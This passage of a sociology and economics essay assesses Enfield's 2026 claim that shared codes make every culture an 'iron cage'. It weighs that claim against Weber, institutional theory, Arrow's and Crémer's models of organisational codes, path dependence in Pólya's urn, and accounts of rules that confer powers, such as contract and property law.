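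In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions now drive bureaucratisation, as the competitive market once did. They don't say that Weber was wrong about the past. They also point out that, paradoxically, managers who act rationally make their organisations more alike by trying to change them.

### Civil service reform in American cities

In a test of this idea, also published in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Before the reform, the party that won an election gave municipal jobs to its supporters. The reform replaced this with examinations and secure tenure, so cities that adopted it hired officials close to Weber's ideal.

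Tolbert and Zucker compared cities in states that required the reform with cities in states that left the choice to them. The reform spread quickly where states required it and slowly elsewhere. Where cities could choose, their reasons for adopting it seemed to change over time. Among early adopters, characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped to predict whether it would reform, as one would expect if cities were responding to their own problems. Among late adopters, these characteristics no longer predicted reform. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that by then a proper city was expected to have examinations.

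The inference is reasonable but indirect. It rests on the finding that measures of need stopped predicting which cities adopted reform, not on observations of anyone seeking legitimacy. Suppose the first cities to reform had to invent their own examinations, and later ones could copy them for almost nothing. Cities with only a mild need would then adopt late, for ordinary reasons of efficiency, and the measures of need would become weaker predictors in the same way.

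Researchers later looked more closely at hospitals' motives and results. In 1997 James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell examined more than 2,700 American hospitals that had adopted total quality management, a system for improving routine work. Early adopters tailored it to their own needs and became more efficient, while late adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy. This supports the two-stage account, in which efficiency comes first and appearances later. In 2009, however, Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss found that the two motives went together. Early adopters hoped both to perform better and to look good, and late adopters feared falling behind on both counts, so the two-stage account is probably too simple.

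A Weberian can accept this as a refinement of Weber's account. Conformity often has practical value, because an employer knows what a clerk who has passed a standard exam can do, and a bank can read accounts kept in the standard form. And if organisations adopt rational-looking procedures that don't help them achieve their purpose, they have begun to treat procedure as an end in itself, as Weber feared.

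The amendment also weakens the claim that the cage is inescapable. Weber thought people could not escape bureaucracy because they would lose essential services without it. Where a procedure is there for show, dropping it would harm little besides the organisation's reputation, so a change in fashion or law might be enough to end it. Decoupling also means that written rules can look stricter than daily practice. People outside the organisation benefit less from this gap, since they usually deal with the written rules.

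### Fatalism, and a looser Weber

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner thought the gloom in this literature came partly from its writers' mood. In "Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy" (1955), he complained that theorists presented bureaucracy as fate instead of asking which parts of it people can change. He had pursued that question himself by distinguishing types of bureaucracy in a factory study. One of his targets was Robert Michels, a contemporary of Weber's, whose "iron law of oligarchy" holds that leaders always end up controlling the organisations they serve. Gouldner replied that such theorists had described only half of a cycle, since leaders can keep taking control away from members only if members keep winning it back.

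The complaint fits Weber's 1909 Vienna speech better than his 1917 writings, in which he proposed ways to keep bureaucracy in check. It also applies to DiMaggio and Powell, who argue that managers produce conformity even by trying to change things.

Stephen Kalberg (1997), the sociologist who gave the *Partisan Review* talk, goes further and denies that the cage was Weber's description of modern society. He reads it as a nightmare that might lie ahead, and says the usual portrait draws on Weber's political and philosophical essays and neglects his sociology. Kalberg writes in *From Rationality to Subjectivity* that Weber's sociological work took each country separately and avoided labelling whole societies "traditional" or "modern". Germany had a centralised state, a weak parliament and passive citizens. The United States had a weak state and a habit of forming civil associations, which Weber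 traced to its Puritan sects. Michel Lallement, in a book reviewed in *La Vie des idées* (2014), likewise finds in Weber several conflicting rationalisations that never merge into one system.

This reading makes Weber harder to refute with examples of modern freedom, since he expected some. But it doesn't refute his claim about the casing, because *The Protestant Ethic* treats the economic order's hold on people as a present fact, not a forecast. Kalberg's point holds better for Weber's later prediction of a single, all-embracing bureaucracy. How close a country comes to that depends on its parliament, associations and law, and Weber judged Germany to be much closer than America.

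## Enfield's view: shared codes narrow every society

In *How to Evolve an Iron Cage*, published in July 2026, Enfield asks why all societies and organisations confine people, whereas Weber and most of his critics ask why a particular kind does. Any culture contains only a tiny fraction of the imaginable values and practices, and languages are selective too. Every language has more than a hundred words and fewer than a hundred million, and Enfield estimates that all its competent speakers share a basic vocabulary of about five thousand. He explains this narrowness by arguing that people coordinate through codes, and that a code is useful only if everyone who needs it has learned it and they seldom change it.

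### Attention and legibility

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can attend to everything. Enfield borrows a scheme from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who divided the matters a person or organisation might decide about into three fields. The active field takes up most of their attention, as next week's staffing might for a shop manager. The monitored field contains things they check and will deal with if something unexpected happens, such as the shop's daily sales figures. The passive field is everything they overlook, such as whether the staff should own the shop. A surprise in the sales figures can put a new problem on the manager's agenda, but nothing in the passive field can, because the manager isn't paying attention to it.

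Enfield compares culture to an online form with some boxes already ticked. People could untick them, but leaving them alone saves effort. He prefers this comparison to Weber's image of ideas as railway switchmen that determine the tracks along which people's actions run. In Enfield's account, culture mostly nudges people, who could in principle decide otherwise.

Scarce attention explains why each person considers only a few things, but not why members of a group consider the same few. Enfield attributes this overlap to people's need for others to understand their actions. He quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who observed that the key to her front door could have had almost any shape, as long as the lock matched it. In the same way, people who deal with one another have to use matching signs, whether or not they want to be alike.

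This differs from the familiar idea that people conform because they like the company of similar people. Both explanations could be true, but if Enfield's is more important, people should conform most in behavior that others have to interpret and vary more in what they do alone. He doesn't test this prediction, and his article synthesizes other people's theories and findings.

### A village of 500 people

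The need for matching signs increases as a group grows. In a group of *n* people, each person can pair with *n* − 1 others. Because *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A band of 25 people contains 300 pairs, a group of 150 contains 11,175, and a village of 500 contains 124,750.

Any two of those villagers may need to deal with each other, so they can't rely on signs that only close friends understand. Enfield concludes that a code has to be impersonal, meaning it works the same way whoever uses it. For example, a buyer can act on a price tag without knowing the seller or what led to the price. The code also has to be small enough for everyone to learn, and stable, because a villager who changes the meaning of a word on their own becomes harder for the other 499 to understand. Languages do change, but gradually, through small innovations that leave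 most of what speakers share the same.

The figure of 124,750 somewhat overstates the problem. If every pair had a private code, each villager would need to learn only 499, and most would deal regularly with far fewer people than that. A village ten times larger would have about a hundred times as many pairs, but each person would have only ten times as many codes to learn. Enfield's conclusion still holds, because nobody could learn 499 codes, while any child can learn a single shared one.

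Enfield treats organisations as another answer to the same problem of scale. A firm saves its members from negotiating every task afresh, and he describes codes as "tiny pre-made contracts for coordination". Kinship similarly helps people coordinate in societies without firms, since a nephew can know what he owes an uncle before they meet. In both cases people have to learn the roles before they can rely on them, and those who haven't are hard to deal with.

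### What a code costs

A code makes each later exchange easier, but people first have to put effort into learning it. Arrow (1973), in *Information and Economic Behavior*, a lecture to Swedish industrialists, used "code" to mean all the patterns of communication that members of an organisation have to learn. He began by noting that one person can absorb only so much information. An organisation therefore employs many observers, but this saves effort only if they send each other summaries of what they have seen. To keep the summaries short, the staff need conventional signals and forms.

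Learning an organisation's codes is an irreversible investment, because staff can't sell what they have learned. Continuing to use a system they know also takes less effort than learning a new one. Arrow saw a long-run danger of "petrifaction" in this, since an organisation may keep a code after conditions change even if nobody starting again would choose it. He also thought firms must choose between flexibility and efficiency. A firm that prepares for a wide range of signals copes better with the unforeseen, but handles routine business less well than a firm that prepares only for the routine.

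People also give up other codes they could have learned in the same time. Arrow took this further in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), which David (1994) quotes at length in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*. As staff specialise in information that the code handles well, they become "less efficient in acquiring and transmitting information not easily fitted into the code". If that is right, a code influences what an organisation finds out, as well as how its members talk. But the claim is only about efficiency, so a clerk can still notice something that no category covers, but will have to work harder to get anybody else to act on it.

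The remaining drawback on Enfield's list is that a code reaches only those who know it. A failure of this kind led two American fighter jets to shoot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing everyone aboard. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, use the case to show what incompatible codes can do. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots didn't. The Army pilots therefore didn't think the order governing aircraft in the no-fly zone applied to them, and the fighter pilots didn't expect to meet any American helicopters there. The two services also had different understandings of the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft. Sharing the word "aircraft" probably made matters worse, since neither service had a reason to ask what the other meant by it.

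Enfield extends this argument from firms to whole cultures. People spend years learning a language and the common ground that goes with it, and someone who leaves has to start again elsewhere. He adds that people feel this loss more strongly than they should, because they count the effort they have already spent. That effort is no reason to stay, since they can't recover it either way. The reason to stay is that their culture's code already works for them, while they would still have to learn another. Someone who expects a much better life abroad may therefore have good reason to leave and learn a new one.

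### Two words for four problems

Crémer and colleagues turned Arrow's idea into a model in a 2007 journal article that Enfield draws on. A salesman meets clients and describes their problems to an engineer. The two have agreed on a code in advance, but each can learn only a limited number of words, so the code sorts the possible problems into groups and gives each group one word. After hearing the word, the engineer still has to find out which problem in the group the client has, and this takes longer the more problems the word covers.

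Suppose there are *K* words. Word *k* covers *n*ₖ problems, and the salesman uses it with probability *p*ₖ. If *d*(*n*) is the cost of searching through *n* problems, the expected cost of a message is

*D* = *p*₁*d*(*n*₁) + *p*₂*d*(*n*₂) + … + *p*ₖ*d*(*n*ₖ), summed over all *K* words.

For example, a department might deal with four problems, A, B, C and D. Problem A makes up 70% of its cases, and the others make up 10% each. The salesman and the engineer can learn two words, and each word carries a penalty of one unit for each problem it covers. The table lists the possible kinds of two-word code.

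| What the two words cover | Expected cost of a message |
|---|---|
| A alone; B, C and D together | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 |
| A and B; C and D | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 |
| B alone; A, C and D together | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 |

The best code gives the common problem a word of its own and costs 1.6. Crémer and colleagues prove that, in general, an efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones. Here the three rare problems share a word, much like the uncommon jobs in Star's residual categories. An engineer who hears that word learns little more than that the problem isn't A.

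### The price of a common language

A second department might have B as its common problem, which makes up 0.7 of its cases, while each other problem makes up 0.1. Using its own code, with a separate word for B, it would also average 1.6 per message. But if the two departments want to pass clients to each other, their salesmen and engineers need a common code.

If both departments have the same number of clients, A and B each make up 0.4 of the combined cases, and C and D make up 0.1 each. If A had its own word, the word in a message would cover an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 problems. Letting each word cover two problems lowers the average to 2.0, however the problems are paired. With the common language, the average for each department is therefore 0.4 higher than it was with its own language.

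Whether a common code is worthwhile depends on what the departments gain by working together. Suppose each client brings in 1 and each unit of search costs 0.3. A client is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.52 to departments with separate codes, and 1 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.40 to departments with a common one. Sharing a code is worthwhile only if it lets them serve over 30 percent more clients, for instance by sending one department's overflow to an idle engineer in the other. They could also keep separate codes and hire a translator who knows both. Crémer and colleagues think managers often do this job.

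Microsoft faced this choice in the 1990s. Its business units reported their finances in their own categories, and its eighteen personnel databases classified people differently. Robert Herbold, then chief operating officer, recalled that managers' answers about staff numbers could charitably be called "poetic". The head of the German business defended the local system because it captured nuances that mattered in Germany. Microsoft imposed common categories anyway. By Herbold's account, managers could then understand one another's figures and make decisions faster. The German manager may also have been right about the nuances, since the model implies that a common code loses some of them even when adopting it is the right decision.

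A low average cost can hide an unequal split between departments. If the first department imposes its own code on the second, the cost per message stays at 1.6 for the first and is 2.8 for the second. When the departments are the same size, this is wasteful because the average is 2.2. But if the first department has a share *s* of the clients, the average is 1.6*s* + 2.8(1 − *s*), which falls below 2.0 once *s* is greater than two-thirds. Beyond that point, the majority's own code has the lowest average cost for the organisation, and the minority bears all the extra cost.

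History can also skew a code. Crémer and colleagues mention that, in an earlier version of their model, a shared code leaned too far towards the needs of its first adopters. When four companies designed the B-2 bomber together, they agreed on a common technical language that closely resembled the one Northrop, one of the four, already used.

The model supports Enfield's claim that wider coordination reduces precision. In the model, someone also chooses the best available code, which is plausible for Microsoft but not for a culture. Arrow thought that a firm's code reflects what its founders expected when they started it, and that it changes only slowly afterwards. An inherited common code could easily lead to a larger loss than the best one, so 0.4 is the minimum loss from sharing in this example.

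However, the loss from a common language depends on how few words people can learn. With three words, the departments could give A and B a word each and leave C and D to share the third. The words each department used would then have an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 possible meanings. Neither department could do better with a private three-word code, so the common language would leave neither worse off. In this example, then, sharing causes a loss only when the departments have different needs and too few words to meet both.

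### Pólya's urn

This explains why people keep a code once they have it. Enfield uses path dependence, in which the order of early events closes off later options, to explain how a society ends up with one code and loses the alternatives. He illustrates it with an urn that contains one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process.

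The chance of drawing black is 1/2 at first. After one black draw, two of the three balls are black, so the chance rises to 2/3, and after another it is 3/4. The chance of three black draws in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row from a fair coin.

Enfield compares Pólya's urn with one filled by tossing a coin, adding a black ball for heads and a white one for tails. By 100 balls, the coin will almost always have produced a nearly even split, whatever the first few tosses were. In Pólya's urn, the first few draws have a lasting effect on the mix. Enfield is right about that, but his claim that the process continues until it reaches an equilibrium "in which black dominates" is wrong for this urn.

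In two draws, the chance of two blacks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two whites is the same. That leaves 1/3 for one of each, so all three results are equally likely. The same holds for any number of draws. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* blacks has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, regardless of the order of the colours, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*.

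Filling the urn to 100 balls takes 98 draws, after which the urn is equally likely to hold any number of black balls from 1 to 99. One colour will have at least 90 of the balls in only about one run in five. In just over half of runs, each colour will have at least 25. The share of black settles down as the draws continue, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

Enfield's story begins with two black draws, which favour black. From there, black has a 7/8 chance of ending up with a majority of the balls in the long run. But it has only about a 27 percent chance of ending up with more than nine-tenths of them, so white usually keeps a substantial share despite black's strong early lead.

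### When one option takes over

In Pólya's urn, early accidents can therefore determine a lasting mix, but lock-in on a single option needs stronger feedback. If 60 percent of the balls are black, the next ball added is black with probability 0.6, so on average the share stays the same.

Suppose instead that someone draws a ball three times, putting it back after each draw, and then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. If a share *x* of the balls is black, the chance of adding a black one is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. At 60 percent black, that chance is 0.648, which is more than 0.6, so the black share tends to grow until almost all the balls are black. If white gets ahead, its share tends to grow in the same way. An even split is possible but unstable, and one colour eventually takes over.

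The economist Brian Arthur modelled competition between technologies along these lines. His adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer technology A and others prefer B, but everyone also gets more from a technology that many people already use. For example, an adopter's preferred technology might be worth 10 to them and the other 8, with each existing user of a technology adding 0.1 to its value. While the two are close, people follow their own preferences. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, because the lead adds more than 2 to its value. From then on everyone chooses A, and B never catches up. Chance will eventually give one of the technologies such a lead, so lock-in is certain, but nobody can predict which technology will win, and it need not be the better one.

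A society's codes can behave like Pólya's urn or like Arthur's technologies, depending on what happens to people who don't follow the same code as others. On the road a mismatch can cause a crash, so the feedback is very strong and a country ends up with one rule. English speakers still say both "sofa" and "couch", because listeners understand either word and a speaker loses nothing by using the less common one. Enfield's legibility criterion requires people to understand each other's signs, but to use the same signs only where a mismatch would cause harm.

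Feedback can also come from the way the parts of a code or an institution fit together. Enfield points out that words depend on one another for their meaning. The French *tu* and *vous* both mean "you", but *tu* suggests familiarity because the speaker could have said *vous*. David makes a similar argument about organisations. An organisation that recruits by family or birthplace, for instance, will find it difficult to promote on merit. Each new procedure has to fit those already in place, so a choice that suited the founders can become hard to change even after its purpose has gone. One of his examples is the American central bank, which has twelve regional banks partly because the banking interests of the main financial centres influenced the law that created it in 1913.

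This gives Enfield a better basis for lock-in than the urn does, but it makes his conclusion less general. Closely connected codes with a high penalty for mismatch are likely to lock in, while loosely connected ones may stay mixed for a long time. He also warns that languages and cultures, unlike the urn, have no clear beginning or end. A language never starts with one black ball and one white, because its speakers have inherited a bias at every stage.

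### Whether every selective system is a cage

Enfield calls cultures iron cages partly because they fill so little of the "conceivable state space". By that measure, anything would count as a cage. Someone who had mastered a thousand cultures would still know only a minute fraction of what is conceivable, and a hermit who had forgotten all culture would know even less. A sense of "cage" that fits a prison, a monastery and a busy port alike can't help anyone compare them. Yet Enfield wants to compare societies. He agrees with Maryanski and Turner that traditional societies confine people more than modern ones, and he remarks that a culture is far roomier than a firm.

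Enfield's observation that a culture is easier to get into than out of gives him a better criterion. He compares culture to a roach motel, a trap that insects can enter but not leave. On this reading, a code confines a person if it gets in the way of something they want to do or say and is hard to get around. Both conditions hold for an applicant with one name, but neither holds for a driver who is happy to keep right, even though the rule removes half of the driver's options. This gives the word "cage" a definite meaning, but it no longer follows that every culture is a cage for all its members, because whether it is one depends on the particular person and code.

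This criterion would miss the people who worried Weber most, because his contented specialists want nothing that the casing denies them. Enfield's claim that culture tells people "even what to want" is meant to cover such cases, but the economic parts of his argument can't support it. In Crémer and colleagues' model, the salesman and the engineer want to solve clients' problems from the start, and the code affects only how efficiently they do so. Arrow's three fields support the claim better, because people are unlikely to want something that stays in the passive field all their lives. But Enfield gives no evidence of how often that happens, or of how hard it is for a stranger, a book or a crisis to bring such a thing to their attention.

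Enfield also argues, against Weber, that people in all societies are rational, in that they set goals, compare ways of reaching them, and ask each other for reasons. This is a fair reply to Weber's remarks about the "irrational impulses" of people outside the modern West. It is a weaker objection to his account of bureaucracy, in which formal rationality is a property of institutions. The members of a village council may reason as well as the officials of a Prussian ministry, but an outsider can predict the ministry's decisions much more easily. Enfield's claim that coordination narrows every society is therefore compatible with Weber's claim that modern offices do it in a new way.

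### Finite words and unlimited sentences

A language has a limited vocabulary and limited grammatical rules, but its speakers can produce an unlimited number of sentences, which makes it an awkward example of a cage. In the model with two departments, each message is a single word. Suppose instead that the salesmen may send two words in a row, and that their order matters. A two-word vocabulary then gives four possible messages, one for each problem, so the engineer never has to search through a group. The search cost falls from 2.0 to 1, but the salesman has to say one more word each time. A vocabulary of five thousand words gives 25 million ordered pairs. Grammar excludes many of them, but speakers can also make their sentences longer.

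Enfield accepts that a natural language is "maximally flexible". He borrows Wilhelm von Humboldt's distinction between *ergon*, the framework that speakers inherit, and *energeia*, their creative use of it. But he maintains that a language is still a code in Arrow's sense, because it takes effort to learn, requires uniformity, and excludes people who don't know it.

All of that is true, and it shows that a language is hard to replace and keeps outsiders out, but not that it prevents its speakers from saying new things to each other. People can describe things they have no word for, as Hanson did when he explained to the Land Registry that his client had only one name. Descriptions take more time than words, and attention is scarce, so people will tend to talk more about things that are quick to say. This is a real influence, but closer to Enfield's nudges and ready-ticked boxes than to a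 cage.

Forms, price tags and lists of occupations differ from languages because they have no grammar. Nobody can combine "surname" and "given name" to produce "person with one name", or put two job codes together to describe a new occupation. A person whom such a code doesn't fit has to explain in a language instead, and the staff have to be willing to read the explanation. Enfield's definition of a code covers everything from prices to entire languages, so it obscures this difference. His argument is much stronger for codes without grammar than for the languages he treats as the clearest examples.

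### People who know several codes

Hardly anyone lives within a single code. Enfield's example is a cardiologist who uses technical terms at work and ordinary English everywhere else. But he argues that people can move among families, firms and clubs because they share a language, which he compares to an operating system into which specialised vocabularies can be plugged. People lose fairly little by leaving a profession's code if they stay within the language, but they lose a lot by leaving the language itself.

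Many people know more than one language, though. Enfield observes that where people regularly move between language communities, the languages tend to become similar in structure, even if they have different origins. Learners carry habits over from their first language, and some of these become normal in the second. This makes a neighbouring language easier to learn, but a speaker who learns it may gain less variety than the number of unfamiliar words suggests. That smaller gain supports Enfield's argument, but if people can move easily between two codes, neither confines them very tightly. Someone who learns a distant language has to work harder but is likely to meet distinctions that no neighbouring language makes.

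In Crémer and colleagues' model, when one engineer deals with two salesmen and all three can learn the same number of words, it is best for everyone to use one code, because a word that the engineer used with only one salesman would take up space in a limited vocabulary. Enfield cites this work as evidence of an incentive against diversity. But Crémer and colleagues call the result "too strong". They expect that an engineer who could learn more words than the salesmen would share some with both and keep others for each. They think the lasting lesson is that each extra dialect brings much less benefit than the one before.

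An engineer of that kind is closer to how people live, and the example suggests a gap in Enfield's reasoning from groups to individuals. A whole group can coordinate only through what nearly all its members know, but each member can use every code they have learned in any group. A nurse might speak Tagalog at home, use medical English on the ward and know the vocabulary of a church choir, although no group she belongs to shares all three. Enfield himself notes that most people know many more words than the five thousand that all competent speakers share. His argument explains why this shared vocabulary stays small, but it doesn't show that any one speaker's knowledge is limited in the same way.

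## The exoskeleton view: shared rules give people new powers

Near the end of *How to Evolve an Iron Cage*, Enfield writes that we can frame the hold of past actions on present ones as constraint ("we live in iron cages") or as possibility ("we wear powered exoskeletons"). Because both images imply a judgment, he offers Humboldt's *ergon* (the inherited framework) and *energeia* (its creative use) as neutral terms. The framework itself built up through past creative use, much as a footpath forms through repeated walks.

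The neutral terms avoid the argument without settling it. Heylighen makes much more of the flattering term, "exoskeleton". In his commentary, the exoskeleton gives humanity "superhuman power", which he hopes will grow into a "Global Brain" of people and machines, and he counts reasoning among the superpowers that codes provide. Enfield had said only that the same facts allow two descriptions, whereas Heylighen makes the factual claim that people without shared rules would lack some abilities altogether. Neither argues for this at much length, and the best arguments come from older work in philosophy and sociology.

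### Rules that create the acts they govern

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the philosopher John Rawls pointed out that a rule may just sum up past decisions. Someone who has often had to decide whether to tell a dying person the truth might adopt a rule about it to save time. But people could lie or tell the truth before the rule existed, and anyone who thinks the rule is wrong for a particular case can set it aside. If all rules were like this, people who reasoned perfectly would not need any.

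Other rules define a practice and create acts that can't exist without them. Anyone can run and slide into a bag on the ground, but this can count as stealing a base only in a game of baseball.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls such rules constitutive and gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States. A knife cuts because of its shape, but people can buy things with the bill only because people accept it as money. That status carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. He contrasts constitutive rules with the rule to drive on the right, which regulates something people could already do.

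Searle was replying to Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who think constitutive rules reduce to ordinary instructions. In their simplified version of property, each of two players uses a piece of land if they occupied it first and stays off if the other did. Once both follow this strategy, neither gains by departing from it, and the instructions can be stated without mentioning rights. Searle objects that this account leaves out the right itself. An owner isn't obliged to use the land, and the other player's duty to keep off doesn't lapse when trespassing becomes profitable. He argues similarly that a person who has made a promise ought to keep it even if most people break theirs, whereas a driver's reason to keep right depends on other drivers doing so.

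Searle seems right about the obligation, but the exoskeleton view doesn't depend on that. Even on Hindriks and Guala's account, a farmer can go to market and come back to find her field unoccupied, which she could not have arranged alone. A constitutive rule may be enough to create a right, but the right is of practical use only if most people respect it. For example, someone who receives a promise can't plan much around it in a town where most people break their word.

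### Wills and contracts

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a central place to rules that confer powers. He was arguing against the theory that laws are orders backed by threats. The law against theft fits that theory, but the law of wills doesn't order anyone to do anything. It gives people a way to decide who will own their house after they die, which nobody could do by strength or cunning.

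Defenders of the older theory could say that the law does threaten people here, because it treats a will without witnesses as void. Hart replied that voiding a will is not a punishment. If a state abolished the penalty for theft, the rule against stealing would still make sense as a standard of behaviour. But if a will without witnesses were just as valid as one with them, the rule about witnesses would no longer exist.

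Contracts show how a restriction can create an option. Suppose a café owner wants a counter built to fit an oddly shaped room. The counter would be worth $10,000 to her and would cost a joiner $4,000 to make, but nobody else would pay more than $1,000 for it. She and the joiner agree on a price of $7,000, so each stands to gain $3,000.

| What happens | Joiner | Café owner |
|---|---|---|
| The joiner builds nothing | 0 | 0 |
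| The joiner builds the counter and she pays $7,000 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| With no contract law, she refuses to pay more than $1,500 | −$2,500 | +$8,500 |
| With contract law, she backs out and pays $6,000 in damages | +$3,000 | −$6,000 |

Without contract law, the café owner can wait until the joiner finishes and then offer him only $1,500, which he will take because his alternative is $1,000. If he expects this, he won't start, and both of them end up with nothing. Paying him in advance shifts the risk to the owner, since the joiner could keep the money and build nothing.

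If a court will enforce the agreement, the owner who backs out owes him the price less the $1,000 he can get elsewhere. She now does better by paying, and because he knows this, he builds the counter. When she placed the order, the law let her make a promise that a stranger could safely act on, which she couldn't do before. Someone who looked only at the day the bill arrives, when the law just takes an option away from her, would conclude that contract law had made her less free.

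The law adds most where people don't know each other, since in a small town the owner's reputation might reassure the joiner just as well. Its power also depends on the cost of suing. A lawsuit would bring the joiner $5,500 more than accepting the owner's $1,500, so if it would cost him more than $5,500, she can still get him to settle for $1,500. The same legal right therefore gives a poor tradesman less power than it gives a large firm.

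Some rules that confer powers merely give back what other rules have taken away. A visa lets its holder travel to a country and ask to enter, but the traveller needs one only because another rule keeps out people without it. The DS-160 form enables people to travel if we take the visa system as given, but compared with open borders, it returns part of a freedom to those who fill it in successfully. The contract more clearly gives people a new power, because the café owner couldn't have bound herself to a stranger without any such rules.

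### Structure, relief and support

The sociologist Anthony Giddens built a general theory on the idea that rules both constrain and enable. He called this idea the duality of structure in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). People can act only by drawing on shared rules and resources, and doing so keeps those rules going. A person who asks for bread in English, for example, helps keep the language in use without intending to.

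Experiments by the computer scientist Luc Steels, which Heylighen describes, show that use can also create a code. Software agents met in random pairs and tried to name things. They strengthened a name when it matched their partner's and weakened it when it didn't. Eventually they all used the same names, though no agent had ever dealt with more than one other at a time. This shows how a structure can arise without a designer, but not whether it is good for the people who inherit it.

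The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) thought people needed institutions because instinct guides so little of their behaviour. Other animals respond to a few signals in fairly fixed ways, whereas humans are open to far more impressions than they can act on. Institutions settle most questions in advance, and Gehlen called the result *Entlastung*, or relief. People have attention left for other things when they don't have to work out every morning how to greet a neighbour, get food or repay a debt.

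The relief Gehlen describes works best when people take their institutions for granted. Gehlen, a conservative who had been a member of the Nazi party, feared that constant questioning would wear institutions down and leave people at the mercy of their impulses. Taking institutions for granted gives people more power to carry out plans but discourages them from questioning their goals. Enfield sees the same danger and remarks in a note that culture becomes "a collection of off-switches for the mind".

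Rawls's essay suggests that people needn't choose so starkly between the relief of following rules and the freedom to question them. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion hasn't understood baseball. But he can argue after the game that four strikes would make baseball better. He is then acting as a reformer rather than a player, and quoting the current rule doesn't answer him. People can therefore enjoy the relief on ordinary days and still question the rules, provided they have some occasion to do so and somebody has to listen. An institution that offers no such occasion is closer to the kind that Gehlen recommended and Weber feared.

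Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, extends the idea of support from action to thought. In *Being There* (1997), he argued that people think well partly because they surround themselves with scaffolding, meaning external structures such as language, notations and institutions that take over some of the mental work. In his words, we "make the world smart so that we can be dumb in peace" (quoted in Stephan and Walter, *Mind invasion*, 2025).

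One of Clark's examples is a market simulation by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. They replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, restricted only by a ban on trading at a loss. Under the rules of a standard auction, these programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Much of what looks like traders' skill may therefore be an effect of the market's rules.

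This is strong evidence that institutions can help their members achieve more. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that institutions also make their members wiser. The auction worked without any trader understanding it, so success inside an institution is weak evidence that people there have thought about what they are doing.

### Wilson's ship

In August 2026 the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson published a commentary on Enfield in This View of Life. He thinks the word "cage" hides what a good symbolic system does for people, and compares such a system to a sturdy ship on a stormy sea. But a ship is useless on land, and Wilson argues that a culture, too, becomes badly adapted to other environments as it becomes well adapted to one.

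Wilson's remedy is a culture that is good at changing. It would state its targets openly, search systematically for different ways to reach them, keep and copy the ways that worked best, and then start again. He regards this as deliberate evolution. He adds that it would still fall under Enfield's concept, because a group needs norms and protections to run the cycle. Its members have to agree on what counts as success, and those who try a variant that fails need to know that they won't suffer for it.

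Wilson doesn't think this ability is unique to modern societies. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who examined three emergencies in tribal societies that happened while an anthropologist was present. Two involved warfare and one a hurricane, and in each the group made a deliberate collective decision. Three cases are enough to show that such deliberation happens, but not how common it is. Emergencies are also unusual because everyone can see that a decision is needed, whereas most of what people in a culture take for granted never comes up for decision.

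One difficulty with the proposal is that some codes are hard to try out in parts. A hospital can test a new handover form on one ward for a month, but a country can't test driving on the left in one district without causing crashes at the boundary. Wilson's cycle suits rules that can be tested in a group whose members deal mainly with each other.

The other difficulty is that a society could run the cycle perfectly, always improving its means, without ever asking whether its targets were worth reaching. It would be highly adaptable and would still fit Weber's description of people who perfect procedures and have stopped choosing aims. To answer Weber, the society would also have to review its targets. It would have no further target to score them against, so people would have to argue about what they value.

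### Who steers, and who can take it off

Engineers build a powered exoskeleton to follow its wearer's movements. Language is fairly similar because, as Enfield points out, speakers choose what to say even though they can't choose which code the people around them use. He also compares culture to the wind that drives a sailing boat. The sailor is in a sense a slave to the wind, but couldn't move without it.

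Institutions fit the exoskeleton image less well, because one person's power is often another person's duty. Searle writes that the purpose of institutional facts is to create power relations. He also holds that even power exercised from above comes from below. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 168* explains this with the example of a judge, who could pronounce the same sentence after leaving office and nobody would go to prison. The judge's power therefore comes from the public's acceptance, but the judge decides how to use it, and a defendant who stops accepting it still goes to prison.

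Searle's example of the Homestead Act shows that such powers can be distributed unequally. Under this American law of 1862, a settler who lived on 160 acres, built a house and farmed the land for five years became its owner. The law gave settlers with no money a way to own land that hard work alone could not have provided. Much of the land had belonged to Native Americans, and the same law turned their loss into other people's legal property, so calling it an exoskeleton describes it from the settlers' side.

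A wearer can also take off a powered exoskeleton at the end of a shift, but nobody can do that with their first language or the expectations they grew up with. A biological exoskeleton, such as a crab's hard outer covering, is much closer to Baehr's shell, which remakes the creature inside it. A crab can shed its covering only after growing a new one underneath, and it is vulnerable until the new one hardens. Jaspers described the loss of a worldview in similar terms.

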